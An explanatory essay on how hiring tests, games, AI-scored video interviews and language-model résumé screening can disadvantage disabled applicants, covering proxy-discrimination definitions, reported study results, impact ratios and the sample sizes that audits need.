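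Errors become harder to correct once the employer starts using the model. If the model recommends someone who does the job badly, a poor rating eventually enters the data, but if it rejects someone who would have been excellent, the employer never finds out. Retraining the model on recent hires makes the problem worse because they include even fewer slow applicants than before. The employer might see its new staff succeed and conclude that the model works well, which may be true for applicants who resemble them.

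### Separating a proxy effect from a legitimate signal

Completion time reaches the shortlist along two causal paths:

- disability → use of assistive technology → time spent operating the page → completion time → model's score → shortlist
- skill → time spent thinking → completion time → model's score → shortlist

Thinking time might be useful to an employer because it depends partly on skill, which also affects how well someone does the job. Time spent operating the test page does little to predict job performance unless the job involves similar pages. But the model receives only the total time, so it penalizes someone who thinks for 35 minutes and spends 10 on the controls as much as someone who thinks for 15 and spends 30 on the controls.

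In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use a diagram of causes like the one above to try to define precisely when using such a variable counts as discrimination. They call a variable a proxy if the protected characteristic influences it and the analyst judges that the variable should not affect the prediction. They call it a resolving variable if the analyst accepts that influence as non-discriminatory.

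Their example of a resolving variable comes from admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women applied to more competitive departments, and within departments their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a fair reason for the gap is treating that choice as a resolving variable.

A model R is free of proxy discrimination, on their definition, if the following holds for every pair of values p and p′ of the proxy P:

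P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The outer P stands for probability. The term "do" means that someone intervenes to set the proxy to a given value, rather than selecting people who already have that value. In the ranking example, raising everyone's completion time from 25 minutes to 45, with accuracy unchanged, would lower every score by 1.5 points, so the model fails the test. A model with any nonzero weight on time would also fail.

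Simply deleting completion time from the data does not always satisfy the definition. Kilbertus and colleagues show that deletion is enough if the proxy has no effect on the other inputs. A time limit creates such an effect, because people who work slowly leave questions blank and so get lower test scores. In a simple linear model, where X is the test score and the two weights are w₁ and w₂:

R = w₁P + w₂X, and X = bP + other causes

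Let P be the applicant's time per question, measured in standard deviations, and let b be the change in test score caused by a one-unit increase in P. If the model's output R gives time a weight of w₁ and the test score a weight of w₂, an intervention that raises P by one unit changes R by w₁ + w₂b. Suppose each extra standard deviation of time lowers the test score by half a point, so that b is −0.5, and w₂ is 1. Removing time from the model sets w₁ to 0, but applicants still lose half a point for each extra standard deviation of time. The two effects cancel only if w₁ is +0.5, so the model would have to use time to offset the lower test score.

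The definition leaves an important choice to the analyst. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, in which every path from the protected characteristic to the decision is a problem unless it runs through a resolving variable, and a benevolent view, in which every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. Completion time does not fit well as either a resolving variable or a proxy. If we call it resolving, the model can penalise people for the time they spend operating a badly designed page. Calling it a proxy would also stop the model from using thinking speed, even for a job that requires it. Labelling only the time spent operating the page as a proxy would be better, but few employers could measure that separately.

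An employer usually cannot tell from its records why applicants had long times and low scores. They might have found the questions hard, or they might have found the page hard. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that different causal structures can produce exactly the same data, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the definition requires a valid causal diagram. One way to find the cause is to change the page and see whether the times fall.

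In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) examine the model's own calculations, so they do not need a causal diagram. They look for "proxy use", meaning any intermediate step that is strongly related to the protected characteristic and also influences the decision. A person must then judge whether the use is acceptable, for example because the business needs it, and only unacceptable uses count as discrimination.

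To measure the first condition, they use entropy (H), which is a measure of uncertainty:

strength = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

X is the result of the intermediate step and Z is the protected characteristic. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once we know Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The strength is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other. To measure influence, Datta and colleagues replace one person's result at that step with the result of another person chosen at random, and calculate how often the decision changes.

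This measure works poorly for a small group. The one-hour rule from the first section rejects all five users of assistive technology and about 50 of the other applicants, but the strength of the proxy is only about 0.06, and the influence is about 0.1. An auditor who looked only for strong proxies would pass this rule.

Datta and colleagues have a good reason to require a relation in both directions. With enough inputs, some combination of them will predict almost any characteristic, so a one-way definition would flag most trained models. They also state that they do not try to capture every kind of indirect discrimination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) raises a related concern about definitions of "use", since some algorithms make slight use of almost every variable, and suggests that auditors might start with the largest uses. That is sensible when time is short, but in the ranking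 example it would make completion time a low priority because its average effect is small.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) compares their definition with the causal one. For them, it occurs when a variable predicts an outcome because the protected characteristic has a causal link to that outcome. Completion time would probably not qualify, because it predicts performance among past hires by reflecting skill, and disability need not affect their performance. On this view, the exclusion of screen-reader users would be a different form of indirect discrimination.

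The same hiring rule can therefore count as proxy discrimination under one of the three definitions but not under another. An employer that reports that its model is free of proxy discrimination tells applicants little unless it also names the definition it used.

### When speed is worth measuring

The case for scoring speed is stronger than the examples so far suggest. Psychologists have long found that people with higher intelligence scores tend to process information faster, although *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* notes that they still debate how strong the relation is and what it means. According to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, some early theorists held that if two people answer the same questions correctly, the quicker one is more intelligent.

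One explanation, described by Furlano and colleagues, is that a faster thinker needs to hold each piece of information in working memory for less time. The psychologist Arthur Jensen went further and suggested that speed might reflect basic differences in the nervous system. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of mental abilities, also includes several kinds of speed among its broad abilities. If speed is part of intelligence, a time limit might make an intelligence test more valid.

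There is also some evidence from hiring. Smith (1999), in *An Investigation of the Determinants and Consequences of Individual Differences*, studied applicants for entry-level jobs who took tests of cognitive ability, perceptual speed and psychomotor speed (how quickly they could make simple movements). Later in the selection process, 531 of them assembled products in a group exercise. The speed tests improved predictions of their performance in the exercise, even after Smith took cognitive ability into account. The improvement was clearest for the number of products, their quality, and ratings of how hard people worked.

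This is good evidence for jobs that resemble the exercise, but much weaker evidence for using completion time on a reasoning test. Smith measured speed with separate tests designed to measure it, and the outcome was performance on a single exercise during selection, not over months at work. Someone who assembles parts quickly will probably produce more of them, but a financial analyst who takes longer over a chart does not necessarily do worse analysis.

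Slowness can be a good sign on difficult problems. Gonthier reviews research in which people with higher ability spent much longer on hard questions, and notes that a long response time may reflect careful checking. Quick answers tend to be correct on easy questions, but this relation weakens or reverses as questions get harder. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* reports that the link between speed and ability has been positive on some complex tasks and negative on others. A model trained on results from an easy test could learn that fast applicants do well, which may be wrong for a difficult test.

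Gonthier has other objections. "Mental speed" covers several abilities, including reaction time, speed of movement and speed of recalling facts, and it is unclear how closely they are related. Motivation and personality also affect how fast people work. And many tests have time limits, so scores on one timed test may predict scores on another partly because scores on both depend on speed.

A similar debate is going on in medical education. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, argue that when everyone has enough time, students who finish late do as well on average as those who finish early. They also cite evidence that speed at one task rarely carries over to another, even a similar one. In one classic experiment, people trained to press one set of keys quickly were no faster than untrained people on a new set.

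In their commentary, Weiner and colleagues argue for abolishing time limits, but they also cite evidence against doing so. In one study, 75 junior doctors imagined that they were alone in an emergency department with 25 patients to see in 30 minutes, and the faster ones made more accurate diagnoses. Weiner and colleagues reply that such conditions are rare and that the study did not test how the slower doctors would have done with more time. They accept that some tasks, such as treating a cardiac arrest, are urgent, and that practical tests of those tasks should keep their time limits.

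Some jobs outside medicine are also urgent. SHL's *Verify Interactive Process Monitoring* tests whether people who will supervise machinery respond in time to changes in the instruments. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* explains that psychologists first used speed tests to predict how well people would do clerical work, with tasks such as searching for and comparing numbers and letters.

But *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* also mentions critics' objection that it remains unclear how much these tests measure thinking rather than things like scanning the page and moving the hand. The difference may be minor for most applicants, but someone who uses a switch may spend most of their completion time moving to the answer and selecting it.

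Even for a job that needs speed, the test has to resemble the work. Consider a job that consists of checking account numbers all day. If a screen-reader user takes a short number-checking test on a page that works properly, with familiar software, the result is informative, and an employer may reasonably care about it. If the numbers appear as pictures that the screen reader cannot read, the result is worthless, however much the job depends on speed. (Whether the law would accept a particular speed requirement is a separate question.)

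A reasoning test for a graduate job usually does not closely resemble the work. Few analysts have to solve a new problem every 18 seconds, and most can return to a difficult one later. An employer might still find that completion time predicts performance among its staff, but that would not justify penalising an applicant who took 45 minutes with a screen reader. The employer would need evidence that such applicants do worse at the job than equally accurate people who took 25 minutes without a screen reader.

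## Disability signals in games, video interviews and résumés

An employer that ignores completion time may still use other data that disability affects. Selection games record clicks and reaction times, video interviews record faces and voices, and résumés list awards and dates of employment. Like completion time, these data can be proxies for disability as well as for qualities an employer wants, such as attention or enthusiasm.

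| What the employer has | How an impairment can change it | What the employer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in a balloon game | Each click takes more effort, or a tremor adds clicks | Willingness to take risks |
| Reaction times in an attention game | The hand moves slowly, or the applicant cannot see the objects | Attention and self-control |
| Labels chosen for photographs of faces | The applicant cannot see the face, or normally relies on context | Emotional intelligence |
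| Facial expression and eye contact on video | Scarring, blindness, autism or pain affects them | Enthusiasm and engagement |
| Voice and words on video | Speech is unusual, or the software mishears it | Enthusiasm and engagement |
| Awards and memberships on a résumé | Their names mention a disability | Narrow interests |
| Gaps between jobs on a résumé | Illness or a long job search causes them | An inefficient career |

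### Clicks and reaction times in games

*Screened Out*, a 2024 report by Luria, Scherer and colleagues for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, describes several of these games. In one, the applicant clicks a button to inflate each of 15 balloons and can stop at any point to collect tokens. Each balloon bursts after a random number of clicks, and a burst balloon earns nothing. The game is supposed to measure risk-taking, decision-making and even sociability. It imitates one from Pymetrics, which the test vendor Harver bought in 2022.

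One blind participant could play only by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks on the buttons. Suppose each click takes such a player four seconds instead of half a second. Inflating every balloon 12 times would take 12 minutes instead of a minute and a half, so the player would have good reason to stop earlier. The software would record fewer clicks, just as it would for a cautious player. This could happen even if the game had no time limit and did not score speed.

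The attention game shows a row of seven objects, each facing left or right, and the player has to say which way the middle one faces. The game repeats this 85 times in quick succession. People usually react more slowly when the outer objects face the opposite way from the middle one than when they face the same way, and psychologists often score tasks like this by comparing the two reaction times.

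That method can remove a constant delay. Suppose one player averages 0.50 seconds on the easier rows and 0.56 on the harder ones, while another thinks just as fast but needs an extra 0.70 seconds to press the key. The second player averages 1.20 and 1.26 seconds, so the difference is 0.06 seconds for both players. A score based on average reaction time would penalise the second player, as would a game that counted late answers as wrong. No scoring method would help someone who cannot see the objects.

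In the arithmetic game, a target number appears at the top of the screen and four bubbles contain sums, such as 3+4. The player pops any bubble that matches the target, but new bubbles replace the old ones every few seconds. Someone using a screen magnifier might see one bubble at a time and not the target. Even if a screen reader could read the sums, they might change before it had finished.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology study

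Luria and colleagues asked 17 disabled people to try these games and other common hiring tests between November 2023 and May 2024. Seven had vision disabilities, seven had cognitive disabilities and six had disabilities that affect walking, and many had more than one type. Eleven had or wanted hourly jobs, and the other six were lawyers or law students. The participants took up to eight simulated assessments over two sessions of up to two hours each, then discussed them in an hour-long interview. The researchers also published the study as a conference paper, *Disqualified by Disability* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2026).

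Only one of the seven participants with vision disabilities could complete the attention game. Two could complete the arithmetic game, and they scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. Most blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the assessments at all.

The situational judgement test had 18 workplace scenarios, each with four possible responses. Of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities, one could not complete it, four scored in the bottom quarter, and two scored in the 67th and 72nd percentiles. Participants in this group complained about how much information the assessments put on the screen.

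In another game, players had three minutes to name the emotions in 40 photographs of faces. The 15 people who completed it averaged 31.2 out of 100. An autistic participant explained that people on the autism spectrum often use social context, which the photographs lacked, to work out how someone feels.

Nine of the 17 had at least one assessment they could not complete because of their disability. Another seven scored below the fifth percentile on at least one.

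The study had no control group, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. In the arithmetic game, 16 of the 17 participants either could not finish or scored below the fifth percentile. These included nine of the ten people without a vision disability, so unreadable bubbles cannot fully explain the results. Other disabilities may have contributed, but so may tiredness or unfamiliarity with the game. The percentiles also depend on who else took the test, and Luria and colleagues used test-preparation sites, where other users may have practised.

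One of those sites offered 25% extra time, and the other offered no specific accommodations. The companies behind them have related businesses that sell tests to employers, but the researchers could not confirm that the employers' versions were the same. Some people also dropped out because of the difficulties they had, so the 17 who remained may have coped better than the original group.

Still, the study is good evidence that some blind and low-vision people cannot use these games, because even a few failures are enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real hiring, or of how much disability lowers the scores of people who finish.

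A much larger study had a more encouraging result for some other disabilities. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, describe a 2023 analysis, covering 400,000 people, of an interactive hiring assessment whose developers had tried to make its scoring models fair. It compared candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and found the developers' methods effective. But blind people were not among the groups it compared, and it could not identify disabled applicants who never asked for an accommodation.

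### Faces and voices in video interviews

In an AI-scored video interview, applicants answer a fixed set of questions on camera without a live interviewer. In *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain that applicants usually have a short time to prepare and a strict time limit for each answer. Software then uses cues such as facial expression, eye contact, pitch and word choice to estimate how engaged or excited they are, based on data from previous successful candidates.

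An impairment can change these data without changing how interested someone is in the job. One participant in the study by Luria and colleagues had a severe facial disfigurement from a shotgun blast and could not really smile or frown. A participant with a vision disability pointed out that blind people may not know how to smile continually. One person interviewed by Kameswaran and colleagues found eye contact painful on some days, so the same applicant might score differently a week later.

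Luria and colleagues tested video interview software that classified the face in each answer as happy, neutral, disgusted, angry, sad or surprised. Fourteen participants completed the interview, answering nine questions each. The software classified only one person as happy, in two answers, and labelled that person's other seven answers "disgust". Across all participants, 40% of the labels were "neutral", 18% "angry" and 17% "surprise".

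It seems unlikely that somebody was disgusted by seven of nine routine interview questions, so the labels are probably a poor measure of what people felt. But the researchers had no figures for non-disabled people, who may also look neutral or cross when they talk to a camera. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust the software but cannot show that the software treats disabled people worse.

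This system analysed only faces, while many others also transcribe or analyse speech. Luria and colleagues cite research showing that automated speech systems perform worse for speakers with various disabilities. If the software transcribes an answer incorrectly, it may give the applicant a low score because of the error. A deaf participant said that signing would convey tone more accurately, but applicants would probably not know whether the software could process a signed answer.

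Kameswaran and colleagues asked 19 disabled people in the United States what they thought of video interviews scored by software, speaking to 11 in focus groups and eight individually. The researchers showed them a marketing video from HireVue, a large vendor, and explained how such software turns measurements into scores. Participants viewed the technology very negatively, although a few liked being able to interview at home and at a convenient time.

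Many participants expected the software to penalise behaviour that was unusual but irrelevant to the job. One neurodivergent participant thought it would deduct points for an unusual tone of voice and for difficulty looking at the camera. Some said they hid such traits in interviews by rehearsing answers and monitoring their gestures, which took considerable effort. Participants also missed having an interviewer they could explain themselves to.

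Time limits were a problem here too. A participant with dyslexia found it hard to answer on the spot with little chance to correct mistakes. In an earlier interview without AI, an employer had sent her the questions in advance and allowed five minutes between them. Employers could do the same in recorded interviews.

The study helps explain why disabled people might avoid these interviews, but it did not measure how the software scored anyone. Only nine of the 19 participants had taken an AI interview, and none of the four blind or low-vision participants had. The nine reported no success, but most applicants fail at this stage. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, so worries about facial scoring may not apply to its current product.

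Kameswaran and colleagues also write that platforms such as HireVue have features that detect disability automatically. They acknowledge that it is unclear how these features work, and suggest that the software probably flags statistically unusual faces or speech. Participants strongly objected to automatic detection because it would take away their choice about whether to disclose a disability. The objection is reasonable, but the study offers little evidence of what the features do. Software could also give unusual faces low scores without detecting disability.

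These interviews would affect some disabled applicants more than others. Someone with a speech impairment might score badly, while a wheelchair user whose speech and expression are typical might score as well as applicants without disabilities.

### Disability-related awards on résumés

A résumé can reveal a disability through an award or membership, even if the applicant never mentions it directly. Glazko and colleagues tested how GPT-4, then a leading language model, responded to such signals. They took the résumé of one of the authors, a graduate student in computer science, and made a second version that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. All four additions mentioned disability, either in general or as one of five specific conditions, and together made up less than 7% of the text.

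The researchers then gave GPT-4 both versions and a real advertisement for a student research job, and asked which candidate was more suitable, repeating this ten times for each condition. The version with the additions had more achievements and was otherwise the same, so GPT-4 should always have chosen it, but it did so in only 15 of 60 trials. They also tested a customised GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people and to apply principles of disability justice.

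| Disability mentioned | Times out of 10 that GPT-4 preferred the version with awards | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4's explanations of its rankings suggest that it associated disability with weaker or narrower work. It described the candidate with the cerebral palsy awards as having a narrow research focus, although the research was the same in both versions. It said the candidate with the autism awards showed less emphasis on leadership, despite the extra leadership award. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but the rankings also favoured the version without the disability-related awards. In separate checks, GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability.

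Instructions alone raised the total from 15 to 37, so an employer could reduce this bias without retraining the model, but they made no difference for depression. The experiment used one résumé, one job and ten trials per condition, so it shows that the bias existed but gives only a rough idea of its size. The model is also now several generations old.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, each of which made 70,800 choices between two résumés across 177 occupations. On average, the 20 models trained to follow instructions, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, a split of about 48% to 52%. The effect was about as large as that of having six months less education. It varied between models, and some favoured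 disabled candidates.

This is far smaller than the bias Glazko and colleagues found, but newer models may not be the only reason. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's disability status in a separate block of text and added no awards. A model might treat such a statement fairly and still infer from disability-related awards that a candidate has narrow interests. Job applicants do state their disability status explicitly, mostly on application forms. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) used the three answers these forms commonly offer: yes, no and "I do not want to answer".

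Human employers appear to be more biased against disabled candidates than the models are. Wang and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which disabled candidates received 41% fewer positive responses, and Ameri and colleagues found a 26% gap for American accounting jobs. The comparison is imperfect, because the employers could respond to both candidates or neither, while the models had to choose one. But it suggests that replacing a recruiter with a language model could reduce this particular bias.

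Small penalties can add up when hiring has several stages. Suppose the impact ratio for disabled applicants is 0.94 at the résumé stage, 0.9 in a game and 0.9 in a video interview. Each ratio is above the 0.8 warning level, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.76.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the penalty to post-training, in which developers further train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They compared ten post-trained models with their original versions and found that the disability penalty was 152% larger after post-training. However, the original models barely responded to qualifications. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications than before.

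The researchers also examined the safety-related part of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a model with fully open data. Disability came up in this data slightly less often than race or gender, but there was 34% less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women and men, and 40% less than for racial groups. This may help explain why post-training favoured women and black candidates but not disabled ones. Testing that explanation would require changing the data and retraining the model.

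### Gaps in employment

Employment gaps can also be a proxy for disability. Disabled people may have gaps because they stopped work for illness or treatment, or because they took longer to find a job. Nugent and Scott-Parker (2022), in *Recruitment AI has a Disability Problem*, note that disabled people are more than twice as likely to be unemployed as non-disabled people. Past discrimination can therefore leave a gap that discourages the next employer from hiring the applicant.

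Suppose an employer rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year, and 20% of disabled applicants and 10% of others have such a gap. The employer rejects disabled applicants at twice the rate of others, but 80% of them still pass, compared with 90% of others. The impact ratio is 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold below which the four-fifths rule indicates possible adverse impact.

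There is less evidence on how hiring software treats résumé gaps than on how it treats awards. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which recruitment tools wrongly treated gaps and unusual career paths as inefficiencies. Its 17 interviewees, all blind or partially sighted job seekers, felt that AI hiring systems misrepresented them professionally, but the study did not test any software.

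Wang and colleagues found that when a résumé listed no work experience, post-trained models applied an extra penalty to disabled candidates, as they did to women and black candidates. Having no experience is different from having an employment gap, but the result shows that missing information can count more heavily against some groups than others.

Job seekers more broadly also worry about having their careers misread. In *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed posts on the Reddit forum r/jobs and found that "improper interpretations of qualifications" was one of four main complaints about fairness.

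### Which signals would remain on an accessible test

Making a test accessible would remove some of these signals but not others. Properly labelled buttons that respond to the keyboard would make the balloon game much better. The arithmetic game could present the same sums as ordinary text that stays on the screen. Screen-reader users might still take longer, as blind people did even on the accessible websites in the Disability Rights Commission's study, but they could attempt every question.

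Other games are harder to make accessible because seeing is part of the task. A text description saying that the middle object faces left would give away the answer, as would labelling a photograph "angry man". An employer that needs to measure attention or social skill in blind applicants would have to use a different test and have evidence that the two tests measure the same thing.

Personality questionnaires can disadvantage disabled applicants even when the format is accessible. A screen-reader user can easily respond to "I enjoy working with others" on a well-built page, but an autistic or depressed applicant may honestly disagree and lose points. Luria and colleagues argue that traits such as positivity have no clear link to most jobs. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) describes a lawsuit over assessments that allegedly filtered out people with mental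 health conditions.

A fully accessible video platform would still record the same face and voice. The disadvantage comes from how the software learned to interpret them, so the employer would have to change the scoring or stop using it. Résumé screening has no test page to make accessible. A model penalizes disability-related awards because of associations it learned, while either a model or a recruiter's simple rule may penalize employment gaps.

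When employers use completion time, both the test page and a trained model can contribute to disabled applicants' disadvantage. Accessible design can therefore remove only some of the harm, and it does nothing about a biased résumé ranking.

The signals also differ in how clearly they identify disabled people. Membership in an association of deaf students strongly suggests that an applicant is deaf, so an auditor could find it by searching for words related to disability. A long completion time or a low game score could have many causes.

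Applicants have some control over what their résumés reveal. Some of the researchers who worked with Glazko had been advised to leave disability-related items off theirs. Omitting these items may avoid the penalty, but it also means giving up credit for a scholarship or leadership award. Applicants can't leave out a slow click in a game or the lack of a smile in a video interview.

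## Looking for exclusion in applicant records

An employer that uses an online test can usually see how many people started it, how many finished, what they scored and who passed. It can compare pass rates between groups only if it knows who belongs to each group, and it rarely knows who used assistive technology.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The usual check is the impact ratio. Suppose 475 of 950 non-disabled applicants and 22 of 50 disabled applicants pass a test. Their selection rates are 50% and 44%, so the impact ratio is 44 ÷ 50, or 0.88. This is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so an employer that relies on the rule would not investigate further. But the 28 disabled applicants who failed may include all five applicants who used assistive technology. Then 49% of the other 45 passed, almost the same rate as for non-disabled applicants, and the impact ratio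 for the five is zero.

If a share *s* of disabled applicants cannot pass and the rest pass as often as non-disabled applicants, the impact ratio is 1 − *s*. A test could therefore exclude up to a fifth of disabled applicants without the ratio falling below 0.8. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" when a system looks acceptable for every group in the report but harms a subgroup.

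The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 1978 to enforce a law on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Test vendors have built their own checks around it. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, read the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed unequal selection rates or legal compliance, and every company that made a concrete claim relied on equal outcomes between groups. Several said they build a model, compare selection rates, remove inputs that correlate with the protected characteristic, and compare again.

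Without a record of disability, a vendor cannot make these comparisons for disabled applicants. A claim that a test is free of bias may therefore cover only sex and race. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software also cover only race and gender, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*. The websites cannot show what vendors did privately, and their practices may have changed since 2019.

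The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Raghavan and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule has no clear equivalent for rankings, so a vendor may choose a cut-off and check the ratio there. The earlier ranking model gives completion time a weight of 0.3. Suppose that users of assistive technology are as accurate as everyone else but all take 45 minutes instead of 25. If the top 90% of applicants pass, the users' selection rate is 0.48 times that of the whole pool. The ratio falls to 0.13 if the top half pass, and to below 0.01 if only the top 2% do. A check at the 90% cut-off would therefore greatly understate the effect on a shortlist.

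Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that biased decisions at an early stage distort the sample at later ones. An employer might find that disabled candidates do well at interview because the test has already removed those who struggled with the page. The employer should therefore count everyone who started the test, including people the system recorded as withdrawn.

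### How many applicants a comparison needs

Even an employer that knew which applicants had used assistive technology would often have too few of them to draw a conclusion. If 2% of applicants are shortlisted, as in the opening example, five applicants who are as qualified as the rest would all be left out by chance about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

The employer would need 149 such applicants, with none selected, before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is the smallest *n* for which 0.98ⁿ falls below 5%, the threshold researchers often use. If five in every thousand applicants use assistive technology, the employer needs nearly 30,000 applicants in total. The table shows how the numbers change with the pass rate.

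| Share of all applicants who pass | Chance that five equally qualified users all fail | Users needed, if none pass | Total applicants, at five users per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 | 29,800 |

An employer should check who falls below the test's pass mark before it looks at the final shortlist. If half of all applicants pass but all five who use assistive technology fail, that is already worth investigating.

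These figures are for total exclusion, which is the easiest kind to detect. Suppose instead that a slow page halves the users' chance of making the shortlist, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the employer would need about 1,000 users, and therefore about 200,000 applicants. Few employers receive that many for comparable jobs.

Small numbers also produce false alarms. If an employer drew 20 names at random from 950 non-disabled and 50 disabled applicants, the list would include no disabled applicants about 35% of the time, and their impact ratio would be zero. If it included two, disabled applicants would have the higher selection rate, and the ratio for non-disabled applicants would be 0.47. Both groups' ratios stay above 0.8 only if the list includes exactly one disabled applicant, which happens about 38% of the time. A fair draw would therefore fail the four-fifths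 rule about 62% of the time.

Checking many subgroups makes false alarms more common. An employer that tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but requires more people in each subgroup. At a 50% pass rate, it requires nine instead of five.

Auditors often leave out very small groups because their results are unstable. Tomar's own audit, which uses US census data, drops any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. This is reasonable statistically, but a hiring audit with the same rule would omit the five users of assistive technology. The audit report should at least list the groups it could not assess, so that readers do not assume the audit found no problems for them.

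Tomar also recommends publishing each result next to a baseline that shows how much it would vary by chance. In the census experiments, hiding race and sex labels changed the audit's recommended method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. A hiring audit could similarly report, for example, that it found no users of assistive technology on the shortlist and that chance alone would produce this result 90% of the time.

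The 37% may make the experiments seem more reassuring about missing disability data than they are. Tomar hid labels from the methods that used them to adjust a model, but measured the results with the full labels. An employer that does not know who is disabled cannot measure its results this way.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

Comparing selection rates is a test of group fairness, also called statistical parity, which requires a system to select roughly the same proportion of each group. In Trewin's example, 5% of the applicants are disabled, so one of the 20 people on the shortlist should be disabled.

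Trewin objects that this requires explicit information about disability, which employers often lack. It can also conceal discrimination within the group. An employer could meet the target by shortlisting a wheelchair user who took the test with a mouse, while rejecting all five users of assistive technology. Testing every subgroup is impractical because there are too many and most are too small. *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics.

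Trewin's remaining objection is that group fairness cannot accommodate genuine differences between groups, such as differences in qualifications. This is true, but employers should use the argument carefully, because they may mistake disabled applicants' lower scores on an inaccessible test for a genuine difference.

Trewin sees more promise in individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar applicants alike. In their survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the condition takes this form, with slightly different symbols:

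D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and f gives each one's chance of an interview. D is the difference between those chances, d measures how different the applicants are in ways that matter for the job, and L is a constant that sets how strict the condition is. If L is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points for each unit of d.

This check is appealing because an auditor can do it without knowing who is disabled, but choosing d is difficult. For example, two equally accurate applicants might take 25 and 45 minutes, where the standard deviation of completion time is 4 minutes. If d covers only accuracy, the applicants are identical and must have the same chance of an interview. If d also includes completion time in standard deviations, they are five units apart, and their chances may differ by up to 50 percentage points. The same selection system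 could therefore fail the check under the first measure and pass under the second.

Trewin warns about this and suggests measuring similarity by relevant experience and test scores instead. But a time limit also affects test scores. In the earlier 40-question example, two equally accurate applicants scored 32 and 17.6 because one used a screen reader and ran out of time. Comparing their total scores would make them look very different, while comparing their accuracy on the questions they reached would make them look alike. An employer using accuracy would have to set a minimum number of questions, or someone could answer three easy ones and stop.

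A shortlist fixed at 20 also breaks the strict condition, since the 20th and 21st applicants may be almost identical. An auditor would do better to compare similar applicants' scores than their final decisions. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that enforcing consistency between individuals can widen gaps between groups, so group outcomes still need checking where the data exist. Most research on fair hiring algorithms still aims primarily at group fairness, according to He and colleagues.

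### Asking applicants about disability

The most obvious way to fill the gap in the data is to ask applicants. Many application forms include a voluntary question about disability, but it is usually very broad. The definition in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, taken from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon, includes blindness, asthma, diabetes, depression and cancer. An employer cannot tell from a "yes" whether the applicant used a screen reader. Asking whether applicants used assistive technology during the test would be more informative, and arguably less intrusive because the question is not about a medical condition.

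The answers may also mislead if disabled applicants who disclose a disability differ from those who do not. Suppose that 20 of the 50 disabled applicants disclose a disability and 10 of them pass, while 12 of the other 30 pass. The employer's records would show a 50% selection rate for disabled applicants and almost exactly the same rate for everyone else, even though the true ratio between the two groups' rates is 0.88.

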